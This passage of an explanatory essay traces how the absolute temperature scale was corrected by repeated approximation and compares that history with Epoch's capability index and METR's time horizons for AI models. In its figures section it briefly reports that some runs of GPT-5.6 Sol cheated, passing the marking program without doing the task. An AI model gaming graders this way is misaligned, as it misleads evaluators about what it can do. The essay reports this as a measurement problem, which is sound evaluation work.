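The result also bears on the steam calculation of 1848. If air nearly obeys Mayer's hypothesis, then μ multiplied by the temperature measured from the air's zero should be about 1,390 at every temperature. The steam figures gave 1,357 at 0°, 1,431 at 100° and 1,537 at 200°. Joule and Thomson attributed the discrepancy to the density that Thomson had assumed for steam. It disappears if steam at 100° has 1/1,645 of the density of water instead of 1/1,693.5, and steam at 200° is about 10% denser than the gas laws predict. With these densities, the 1848 scale would read about 176 when the air thermometer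 reads 200, instead of the 180.4 that Thomson had calculated.

### The corrections for air

To derive a correction from the cooling, Joule and Thomson wrote a formula for the pressure of air in terms of its density and absolute temperature. Its leading term is the ideal gas law, and further terms allow for small departures from that law. They chose the constants to fit Regnault's measurements of how air expands and compresses, and their own measurement of the cooling at 17°.

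The formula gives the absolute temperature of melting ice. Extrapolated to zero density, Regnault's coefficients for thin and dense air give a pressure increase per degree of 0.00365343 of the pressure at 0°, whose reciprocal is 273.72. Joule and Thomson adopted 273.7 as the probable value, with an uncertainty of two or three tenths of a degree. The true figure is 273.15, about half a degree lower, so their stated uncertainty was too small. Their own calculations gave some sign of this, because another formula for air, taken from Rankine, led to about 272.8 from the same experiments.

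They then calculated what an air thermometer would read at each absolute temperature. The table gives the reading minus the absolute temperature counted from freezing, for air at the standard density or pressure.

| Absolute temperature from freezing | Constant-volume air thermometer | Constant-pressure air thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | +0.030 | +0.040 |
| 40 | +0.040 | +0.048 |
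| 60 | +0.037 | +0.047 |
| 80 | +0.022 | +0.028 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.180 | −0.202 |
| 300 | −0.409 | −0.438 |

Regnault's standard instrument, a constant-volume air thermometer, read about 0.04° too high at 40° and 0.41° too low at 300°. Up to about 200°, it was off by less than the 0.2° Regnault allowed for experimental error.

Joule and Thomson gave the first good reason to think that the intervals on the air scale are nearly right by a standard defined without reference to air. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a later paper, credits them with establishing this practical agreement. But they had partly chosen the standard themselves, picking from all the possible functions of μ the one that the air thermometer already nearly followed. By the scale of 1848, the same thermometer is off by 20° at 200°. The experiments show that the air scale lies very close to a scale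 on which a general law of engines takes a simple form, which need not have been the case.

The corrections above 100° are also given to four decimal places, but they are less certain than that. For air, the formula extrapolates from the cooling at a single temperature, 17°, up to 300°. It makes the correction proportional to the density of the air, so two thermometers with different amounts of air should disagree. For Regnault's pair in which one bulb held about twice as much air as the other, the thermometer with denser air should read lower by about 0.30° near 260° and 0.45° near 324°. Regnault had found differences of 0.09° and 0.13°. Joule and Thomson noticed that their predicted differences were considerably greater than his, but judged the excess to be within the errors of observation or only just beyond them. If his readings are accurate, they suggest that the correction at high temperatures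 is about three times too large.

Joule and Thomson still relied on the new theory of heat, Joule's figure for the mechanical equivalent of heat and a value for the specific heat of air, though a rough value was enough. They also assumed the general form of the formula for air. Chang, quoted by NYU, concludes that "no simple reductive scheme" was adequate for operationalizing absolute temperature. The 1854 paper supports this, since it needed engine theory, friction experiments, Regnault's tables and apparatus that included a silk handkerchief.

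Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, in the same degrees they were trying to correct. This meant they were using the air scale to find its own errors, though the correction was so small that this could hardly matter to the result.

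## How the gas scale was corrected by repeated approximation

Joule and Thomson's correction is circular in its arithmetic as well as its measurements. Calculating it requires the absolute temperature of the gas, which the experimenter can't know until he has made the correction.

Physicists began by using the gas thermometer's uncorrected reading in place of the absolute temperature. This introduced an error, so they had to show either that it was negligible or that repeating the calculation would remove it.

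### Callendar's formula

The usual method comes from the British physicist Hugh Callendar, who presented it to the Royal Society in 1886 and published it in 1887. NYU credits the formula jointly to Callendar and the French chemist Henri Le Chatelier, but Le Chatelier seems only to have passed it on. He was a co-author of the textbook *High Temperatures*, whose chapter *Standard Scale of Temperatures* presents it as "a method of calculation indicated by Callendar". The formula is

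*pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*,

where *T* is absolute temperature, *R* is a constant and φ is a small fraction that measures how far the gas departs from an ideal one. For air,

φ = 0.001173 × (*p*/*p*₀) × (*T*₀/*T*)³,

where *p*₀ is normal atmospheric pressure and *T*₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. At that temperature and pressure, air takes up about one part in 850 less room than an ideal gas would.

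The number 0.001173 comes from the porous plug. Let δ be the cooling for a pressure drop of one atmosphere, and *S* the specific heat of air. The heat needed to bring the air back to its original temperature is then *S*δ. For a gas that obeys the formula above, thermodynamics makes this heat equal to 3φ*RT* at atmospheric pressure, so

φ = *S*δ / (3*RT*).

For air, *S* is about 3.5 times *R*, and δ is about 0.275° at the freezing point, which gives φ = 3.5 × 0.275 / (3 × 273.15), or about 0.00117. The cube appears because Joule and Thomson found in later experiments, between 4° and 96°, that the cooling was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the absolute temperature, and the formula divides by *T* again.

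Callendar's corrections were much smaller than Joule and Thomson's of 1854. For a constant-volume air thermometer he got errors of 0.04° at 200° and 0.09° at 300°, where they had 0.18° and 0.41°. He attributed their larger values to Regnault's figures for the expansion of air at different densities, which they had used in their formula. Callendar's corrections also fit Regnault's readings better. For Regnault's two air thermometers, one with twice as much air as the other, they imply differences of about 0.06° near 260° and 0.10° near 324°, each within 0.03° of what Regnault found. That is well inside Regnault's experimental error, so the close match may be partly luck.

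### One temperature worked through

Suppose the formula is exact, melting ice is at 273.15 on the absolute scale, and an air thermometer at constant pressure *p*₀ is in a bath at exactly 50°. The volume of the air is then proportional to *T* − φ*T*.

| True temperature, °C | *T* | φ*T* | *T* − φ*T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273.15 | 0.3204 | 272.8296 |
| 50 | 323.15 | 0.2289 | 322.9211 |
| 100 | 373.15 | 0.1717 | 372.9783 |

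Two-point calibration gives a reading of

100 × (322.9211 − 272.8296) / (372.9783 − 272.8296) = 50.0171,

so the thermometer reads 0.0171° too high.

The experimenter knows only the reading, 50.0171°, and the values at the two fixed points, from which he can calculate the figure 322.9211. To find *T* he has to add φ*T*, which depends on *T*, so he calculates it using 50.0171° as an approximation. This gives φ*T* = 0.228901 instead of the correct 0.228925. The corrected temperature is 49.99998°, so the error falls from 0.0171° to about 0.00002°. Dividing by 1 − φ instead of adding φ*T* would leave an error of about 0.00004°.

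The experimenter can then put 49.99998° into φ and calculate again. Each round multiplies the remaining error by about 2φ, or 0.0014, and reverses its sign, so the first estimate of *T* can be very poor. The table shows the results when that estimate comes instead from an alcohol or a water thermometer, while the volume still comes from the air thermometer.

| First estimate | After one round | After two rounds |
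|---|---|---|
| 50.0171 (air) | 49.99998 | 50.00000 |
| 44 (alcohol) | 50.0087 | 49.99999 |
| 26 (water) | 50.0382 | 49.99995 |

The absolute temperature of melting ice can be found in the same way. Without correction, this air thermometer gives 272.42. One round of correction, using that figure in φ, gives 273.151, which is 0.001 too high.

### When the circle would do harm

Each round reduces the error because φ is small. If φ were larger than one half, each round would increase the error. According to the formula, air at the freezing point would reach that value at about 430 atmospheres, but the formula is not reliable at that pressure.

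The cooling data cause little trouble for a different reason. A thermometer whose degrees are too large gives too small a value for the cooling δ in the porous plug. Over the same range, it also gives too large a value for the specific heat *S* of air, in the same proportion, because each degree takes more heat. These errors cancel in the product *S*δ, which is an amount of heat, so relabelling the scale leaves φ almost unchanged.

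Repetition cannot correct a mistake in the formula. If Joule and Thomson had measured a cooling twice as large as the true one, the coefficient would be 0.002346, and the successive answers would settle just as quickly on 49.983°. An experimenter who checked only that the answers stopped changing would not notice the error.

Repeated approximation also cannot remove an error that all the measurements share. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* reports that Adrien Jaquerod and his colleague Perrot heated several gases in a silica bulb to the melting point of gold. Nitrogen, oxygen, air and carbon monoxide gave values between 1,067.0° and 1,067.5°, and carbon dioxide gave 1,066.5°. The results agreed to within one degree, but all were more than two degrees above the modern value of 1,064.18°.

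### Whether different gases converge

According to NYU, Chang thinks that Joule and Thomson should not in principle have stopped after one correction, however small it was. Physicists needed to see whether the corrections for each gas kept getting smaller, and to show that all the gases led to the same temperature. The calculation for air above cannot show this, because it assumes the formula it uses.

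The absolute temperature of melting ice should be the same whatever gas the experimenter uses, so it provides a test. The chapter gives an early set of calculations by the physicist R. A. Lehfeldt.

| Gas | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 273.08 | 272.8 |
| Air | 272.43 | 273.27 |
| Carbon dioxide | 268.47 | 274.83 or 273.48 |

The two corrected figures for carbon dioxide use different measurements of its cooling. Correction brought the gases' values for the ice point closer together, but hydrogen's, which had been within 0.1 of the modern 273.15, moved further away. With one set of cooling data, carbon dioxide's went from almost 5 too low to 1.7 too high. Calculations published between 1903 and 1908, which used better measurements of how gases expand and compress, put the ice point between 273.11 and 273.174. The convergence therefore came from better data and formulas,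 not from repeating the arithmetic.

Pierre Chappuis, at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in Sèvres, directly compared constant-volume thermometers filled with hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide at a pressure of 1,000 mm of mercury at 0°. In the middle of the scale, the nitrogen thermometer read about 0.01° higher than the hydrogen one, and the carbon dioxide thermometer about 0.06° higher. Regnault had concluded that one gas was as good as another, but his experimental error was far too large to reveal these differences.

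Callendar's method uses data on cooling in the porous plug to predict how far the nitrogen and hydrogen thermometers should differ. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* compares his figures with Chappuis's later measurements.

| Temperature, °C | Chappuis, measured (1902) | Callendar, calculated (1903) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 40 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
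| 80 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

This is good evidence for the correction, because one column comes from comparing pressures and the other from gas escaping through a plug. But the columns are not fully independent. Callendar used a larger cooling for nitrogen than for air partly because it improved the fit. Other physicists made different assumptions when calculating the correction from the cooling and got 0.002° and 0.019° at 50°, so the plug data alone did not determine it.

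The Bureau chose the constant-volume hydrogen thermometer, filled at 1,000 mm, as its standard. Thomson had complained in 1848 that a strict gas scale would have to name one gas at one pressure. The Bureau did that, but by then physicists had a reason for the choice. On Callendar's figures, hydrogen at 50° differs from the absolute scale by 0.0004°, and nitrogen by 0.006°.

Hydrogen was unsuitable for furnaces because it leaks through hot containers and its pressure becomes too high. Experimenters used nitrogen at low pressure instead, without any formal agreement. Callendar's correction for a constant-volume air thermometer at 1,000° was only 0.62°, extrapolated from data below 100°. Nobody could yet measure such temperatures to better than 1°.

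### Platinum wire and the boiling point of sulphur

Callendar promoted a more convenient instrument than the gas thermometer, a coil of platinum wire whose electrical resistance increases as it warms. Harker and Chappuis (1900), in *A Comparison of Platinum and Gas Thermometers*, explain how he defined a platinum temperature, *pt*, by two-point calibration, using the wire's resistance instead of the height of a column.

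Above 100°, platinum temperature falls behind the gas scale. For one wire, Callendar found that the gap up to 600° followed

*T* − *pt* = *d* × [(*T*/100)² − *T*/100],

where *T* is the gas-scale temperature in degrees centigrade and *d* is about 1.57. The value of *d* depends on the purity of the platinum. Since the gap is zero at 0° and 100°, one more known temperature is enough to find it for any wire.

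Callendar and his colleague Ernest Griffiths chose the boiling point of sulphur. Regnault had put it at 448.34°, but their air thermometer gave 444.53°. An error in this value affects the whole platinum scale. With Regnault's figure, *d* would have been about 1.78 for the same wire, and a bath at 200° would have measured almost half a degree too hot.

Regnault's error did not come from treating air as an ideal gas, since correcting for that at atmospheric pressure changes the reading by at most half a degree at 450°. His air thermometers had agreed to within 0.3° in a shared bath, but that did not guarantee that one of them would give the right temperature for boiling sulphur.

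Griffiths argued for the lower figure because, when he used it to calibrate platinum thermometers, his results for the boiling and freezing points of most other substances agreed better with accepted values. Harker and Chappuis found that the corrections behind many of those values were "very uncertain", and they saw no good reason to disregard the substances that fitted badly. They therefore compared platinum thermometers from Kew Observatory directly with the Bureau's gas thermometers.

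Chappuis later measured the boiling point of sulphur as 444.7° with a constant-volume nitrogen thermometer. Callendar and Griffiths had used a constant-pressure air thermometer, and Callendar calculated that the two types should differ by about 0.2° at this temperature.

### The international scales and the kelvin

Machin describes the defined temperature scale that an international conference adopted in 1927. A laboratory calibrated a platinum thermometer at several fixed points, including boiling oxygen and boiling sulphur, and used an agreed formula for temperatures between them. The values of the fixed points had come from gas thermometers. New versions followed in 1948, 1968 and 1990, each closer to absolute temperature (now usually called thermodynamic temperature).

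The 1990 version, ITS-90, is still in use. It assigns exact values to its fixed points, but how closely those values match thermodynamic temperature is uncertain. Machin gives the uncertainty as 0.001° for the melting point of gallium, near 30 °C, 0.013° for the freezing point of zinc and 0.06° for that of copper. At modest and low temperatures, he puts the largest difference between ITS-90 and thermodynamic temperature at about 0.01°.

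Physicists still publish corrections, much as Callendar did. In 2011 a committee of specialists issued its best estimates of the difference between thermodynamic temperature and temperature measured on ITS-90. *2022 Update for the Differences Between Thermodynamic Temperature and ITS-90* (2022) revises those estimates below 335 K (about 62 °C). Above that, according to the BIPM, the 2011 figures still apply because there have been too few new measurements. A laboratory can therefore measure on ITS-90 and add the published difference, instead of measuring thermodynamic temperature directly. Machin's example of a direct method, a thermometer that finds the temperature of argon from the speed of sound in it, can take a week to measure one temperature.

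From 1954 the kelvin, the unit of absolute temperature, was defined by setting the triple point of water, the state in which ice, liquid water and vapour exist together, at exactly 273.16 K. In 2019 physicists redefined the kelvin by fixing the Boltzmann constant at 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This constant links temperature to the energy of molecular motion. The triple point must now be measured, and it is still 273.16 K to within about 0.0001 K.

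Some physicists hope to eventually do without a defined scale. *22IEM02 Publishable Summary* describes a European project to supply thermodynamic temperature directly to users between 4 K and 25 K. ITS-90 combines several techniques in that range, and few laboratories implement it fully.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Investigators get results using a standard they know is imperfect, then use those results to correct the standard. The HPS Podcast, which interviewed Chang about the idea, contrasts it with starting from a solid foundation.

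Hasok Chang distinguishes two ways of improving a standard. In self-correction, results obtained with the standard show that part of the standard was wrong, as when gas thermometers showed that gases are not interchangeable. In enrichment, investigators keep the standard and make it more precise or widen its range, as when they used platinum to extend the gas scale to higher temperatures.

Epistemic iteration differs from the worked example at 50°, where the formula already determined the answer. Chang holds that an abstract quantity has "no pre-existing values" to approach, and that its real values come into being only when someone successfully operationalizes it. He therefore thinks a step-by-step justification is "neither possible nor necessary", provided that each stage leads to a better one.

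Chang uses this history to answer foundationalism, since Regnault had no beliefs about temperature that could stand without support from other beliefs. Chang's coherentism judges each later scale by whether it improves on the one before, such as by being more precise or covering a wider range. He even applies the metaphor of building on firm ground to coherentism. The earth rests on nothing, but people can build on it because it is large and solid and holds things to it.

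Chang is right that physicists did not need to start from something certain, as the water thermometer example shows. His claim about values is less convincing. Once Thomson defined absolute temperature by reversible engines, the ratio between the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water no longer depended on anyone's choice of instrument. That helps explain why estimates from different gases agreed so closely, just as a common cause explains why thermometers agree.

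Chang accepts that nothing guarantees the rounds of correction will converge, so he asks for evidence gas by gas. By 1908, four calculations of the ice point lay within 0.07° of one another. That agreement supports this particular sequence of corrections, but it doesn't show that the method succeeds in general.

In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), the philosopher David Sherry gives a different account of how temperature became quantitative. He credits the Scottish chemist Joseph Black's work, around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish instruments that register differences in temperature from those that register only order. Black treated the quantity of heat in a body as distinct from its temperature. If Sherry is right, an important step came almost a century before Regnault, from the study of heat rather than from correcting thermometers.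 That step was not enough on its own, since Dalton and Haüy knew the difference between heat and temperature but still disagreed about whether the mercury thermometer's degrees were equal.

John McCaskey's *History of 'temperature'* (2020) raises a more basic difficulty. He argues that historians have read modern ideas back into the past by treating temperature as part of the history of the thermometer. He thinks the invention of the thermometer hardly changed the concept, but Fahrenheit's reliable instruments and Thomson's effort to make the degree a unit of measure changed it greatly. If so, it is a mistake to describe the early instruments as poor approximations to the quantity that ITS-90 measures.

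Chang can reply that iteration does not require a fixed concept, only that each new standard respects the old one's meaning and agrees with it wherever both work. The thermoscope and the modern scale share little more than the order from cold to hot. Asking how wrong a reading was makes sense only once there is a definition to compare it with, and absolute temperature has had one only since 1854.

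## Two scales of AI capability that give different pictures of progress

Once physicists had a definition of absolute temperature, they could say how wrong a thermometer was. People who measure the capability of AI models have no such definition. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and score a model by the share it gets right. A higher score usually means a more capable model. But a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right, and nobody can convert a score on one benchmark into a score on another.

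Two research organisations have built scales that cover a wider range. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR reports a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Plotted against model release dates, the index has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, while time horizons have risen exponentially.

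### How Epoch computes its index

Epoch uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing. They estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together, from right and wrong answers. Epoch treats each AI model as a test taker and each benchmark as a single question, and assumes that

*score* = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)).

- *C* is the capability of the AI model.
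- *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes *D*.
- σ is the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Epoch uses the logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

If the slope α is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so these scores correspond to a gap of three units. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, questions of similar difficulty detect small differences between models near that level but little elsewhere, while a wide mix covers a longer range less precisely.

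Nobody knows *C*, *D* or α beforehand, so Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. This lets it compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, an old model scores 27% and a newer model scores 88%. On the harder one, the newer model scores 27% and the latest model scores 88%. The latest model is then six units above the old one. Wedgwood used silver in a similar way to connect his clay scale to Fahrenheit's.

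The formula does not determine the zero or the size of the unit. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. This is two-point calibration, like marking a thermometer at melting ice and boiling water. The other models' values may shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data, even if their own scores have not.

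### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can mark as passed or failed. To find a task's length, METR hires skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without valid timings.

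METR runs each AI model on each task about six times and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − β × log₂ *t*,

where *a* and β are numbers fitted for that model. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half, so log₂ *h* = *a*/β. Substituting this into the curve gives

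*p* = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

This is Epoch's formula with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas Epoch has to estimate it from the scores.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which *p* is 0.8. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. These two horizons imply that β is about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

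### The latest figures

Epoch puts GPT-4 (released March 2023) at about 126 on the index, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. The horizons below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min |
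| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h |

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite, in which only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. It also has to decide how to count runs in which a model cheats, passing the marking program without doing the task properly. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

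On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### One set of results on two axes

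When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The table applies that rule, starting from two hours at a score of 150, which is close to METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

| Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 130 | 7.5 minutes |
| 140 | 30 minutes |
| 150 | 2 hours |
| 160 | 8 hours |
| 170 | 32 hours |

Each row adds ten points to the index and multiplies the horizon by four. A graph of the index against the row number is a straight line, and a graph of the horizon is a steep exponential, but both describe the same models.

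The rule also roughly reproduces the speed of progress. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose 17 points in about 13 months. At five points per doubling, that is 3.4 doublings, or one every 115 days. Metavert gives METR's own estimate as 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. This only checks consistency, because the five-point rule came from comparing the two scales.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August, that the two graphs are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis. He compared METR's horizons with the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. The logarithm of the 50% horizon rises almost linearly with the raw score, with the horizon doubling about every six percentage points.

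Every model attempts the whole suite, so the number of tasks it completes contains nearly all the information that the curve-fitting uses to estimate its ability. In METR's formula, ability is the logarithm of the horizon, so a steady rise in the raw score becomes an exponential rise in the horizon.

Lewis thinks the exponential may reflect how people work more than how AI progresses. In studies of test takers, completion times tend to multiply as questions get harder, and a less able person takes some constant multiple of a more able person's time. If human time doubles with each equal step in difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have a horizon that grows exponentially. Lewis does not think the exponential follows from the arithmetic alone, because METR timed people separately, and tasks that take people longer might not have been harder for AI models in any regular way.

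This account is plausible, but it cannot show that the logarithm is the right measure. Its steps of difficulty are equal because the psychologists' model defines difficulty by the logarithm of time. Lewis accepts that the numbers work with either axis and that choosing an axis is a matter of interpretation. Thomson's two absolute scales were related in the same way, since his 1848 temperature is a logarithmic function of his 1854 temperature.

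### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Lewis rejects the horizon as a measure of capability mainly because of what it implies about one upgrade. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes, an increase of 426 minutes. If equal numbers of minutes were equal amounts of capability, this one upgrade would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

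Exponential growth always adds as much in the latest doubling period as in all the time before it. If horizons double every 129 days, that period is the latest 129 days. Adding a constant to every horizon or converting minutes to hours does not change this, because neither alters the ratio of one increase to another.

These numbers are less certain than the principle. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon extends down to 5.3 hours, less than half an hour above the central estimate for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon rises from 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, an increase of about 40%.

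The argument also relies on an intuition about how large an advance the upgrade was. Someone who values AI by the labour it replaces could answer that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth twice as much. Lewis thinks this reply helps only a little, because people's productivity with AI has not followed time horizons closely. His example makes it hard to read the horizon as a linear measure of general capability, but it gives no positive reason to think the index is linear.

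### The link function and the uniform fluid

A thermometer maker who divided a tube into equal parts assumed that the liquid expanded uniformly. Epoch's link function plays the role of that assumption, with the score corresponding to the height of the column and *C* to the temperature. Nobody has independent values of *C* to check the function against.

The choice of link function matters most for scores near 0% and 100%. The table shows how much capability a model gains between two scores under three link functions, scaled to have the same slope at 50%.

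| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.40 | 1.67 | 0.36 |

With the logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% is nearly six times as large an advance as going from 50% to 60%, but with the straight line it is a slightly smaller one.

Unlike a thermometer maker with one tube of mercury, Epoch can partly test its curve, because a poor curve would predict scores badly. Chess officials tested theirs in this way for Elo ratings, which rank players by their results using nearly the same mathematics. They replaced the normal curve with the logistic because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks have not settled which curve to use. According to Lewis, Epoch's researchers found that the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the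 variation in scores, while a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8%.

Lewis considers this a minor problem, because different curves would leave the overall shape of the graph much the same. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark follows the *same* curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. The index's intervals depend on this assumption, which lets Epoch treat each benchmark as a ruler and use the overlaps between benchmarks to compare the rulers' lengths. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores determine only the order of the models. Physicists were in the same position with thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water.

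The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a puzzle about scales of this kind, which Lewis repeats. Suppose that every question had a sharp threshold, so that all models above it always passed and all models below it always failed. The results would reveal only the order of the models, not the distances between them, even though this sounds like perfect measurement. Item response theory derives those distances from inconsistent successes and failures. Lewis replies that graded success rates may carry real information about ability, provided that they don't come merely from noise.

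METR's curve has a problem that can affect even the order of the models. Lewis reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed makes its 50% horizon *fall* by about a quarter. The extra successes on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, and a steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task. A water thermometer has a similar fault below 4 °C, where the column falls as the water warms. Using one slope, β, for all models should largely prevent this, because one model's extra successes would hardly change it. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version also predicted results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

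### Whether progress really sped up in 2024

Both scales show faster growth from 2024. On Epoch's figures, the index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon metric, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. If the scales were independent, their agreement would be good evidence of a real acceleration.

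Lewis suggests that they may share an error. Around 2024, AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. At the same time, researchers produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the index came to rely more on the kinds of question that the new models were best at, it would overstate how fast they improved in general. In Epoch's fit, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones.

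Roughly a quarter of the tasks in METR's suite, the shortest ones, are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks made up of many actions. Suppose a long task needs ten actions in a row, and a model's success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on the short tasks rises by 5 points, but its chance of completing the long task rises from 35% to 60%. If a model improved steadily, its progress would therefore seem to speed up when it reached the longer tasks. Lewis found that scores began to rise faster at about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out.

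Nguyen and Fithian find another irregularity in the horizon scale. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

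According to Metavert, the best models' horizons went from about 4 minutes in early 2024 to between 15 and 30 minutes by the end of the year. Almost all of this growth was on the flat stretch of the curve, so horizon growth could have sped up in 2024 without a matching increase in ability. But the flat stretch cannot explain the growth since then, from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to many hours, because those lengths lie on the straighter part of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

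As with mercury and alcohol thermometers, it is hard to say which of the two scales is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian measure difficulty on a logistic scale, and human time is uneven relative to it. Someone who took human time as the standard would say that the difficulty scale is uneven. But Nguyen and Fithian's curve has more support than the thermometer comparison suggests, because it predicted results left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

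Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four metrics and concludes that several of them clearly accelerated, apparently in connection with the first reasoning models. According to Lewis, the acceleration appeared in the index, in a subset of its mathematics benchmarks and in a time-horizon measure, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark.

The mathematics subset is weak corroboration. It uses some of the same benchmarks as the index, and only one of them dates from before 2024. The time-horizon measure is more independent, but it may have the same fault where short tasks give way to long ones. WeirdML fits Lewis's suspicion. Its slope is fairly gentle, and because it is a single benchmark, a change in the mix of benchmarks could not have made progress on it seem to speed up. But progress on one benchmark may have differed from progress on others.

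Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The slopes would also be steeper if the newer benchmarks really were more sensitive and Epoch's formula had allowed for this correctly. Lewis did not refit the index using only the older or only the newer benchmarks, because he expected such sparse data to hide any change in the trend. Epoch also accepts that few benchmarks span enough generations of models to test for an acceleration. It thinks the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check, because companies can train models most easily on tasks with verifiable answers.

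### What Epoch and METR say their units mean

Epoch describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about need not be linear in index points. Lewis thinks this claim has no more content than the claim that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145. In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many people had found the first more impressive. Epoch's researchers suggested that the data on early models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the second step seem smaller. Lewis thinks the intervals came from the assumptions of the index's statistical model and that there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

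METR's unit is easier to understand but also easier to misread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model works alone for two hours, because models usually finish much faster than people. It also does not mean the model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

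The two hours are also the time a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, would need. Someone who knows the project well may need far less. If such people were always ten times faster, horizons measured by their times would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the ratio between the two groups' times varied with task length.

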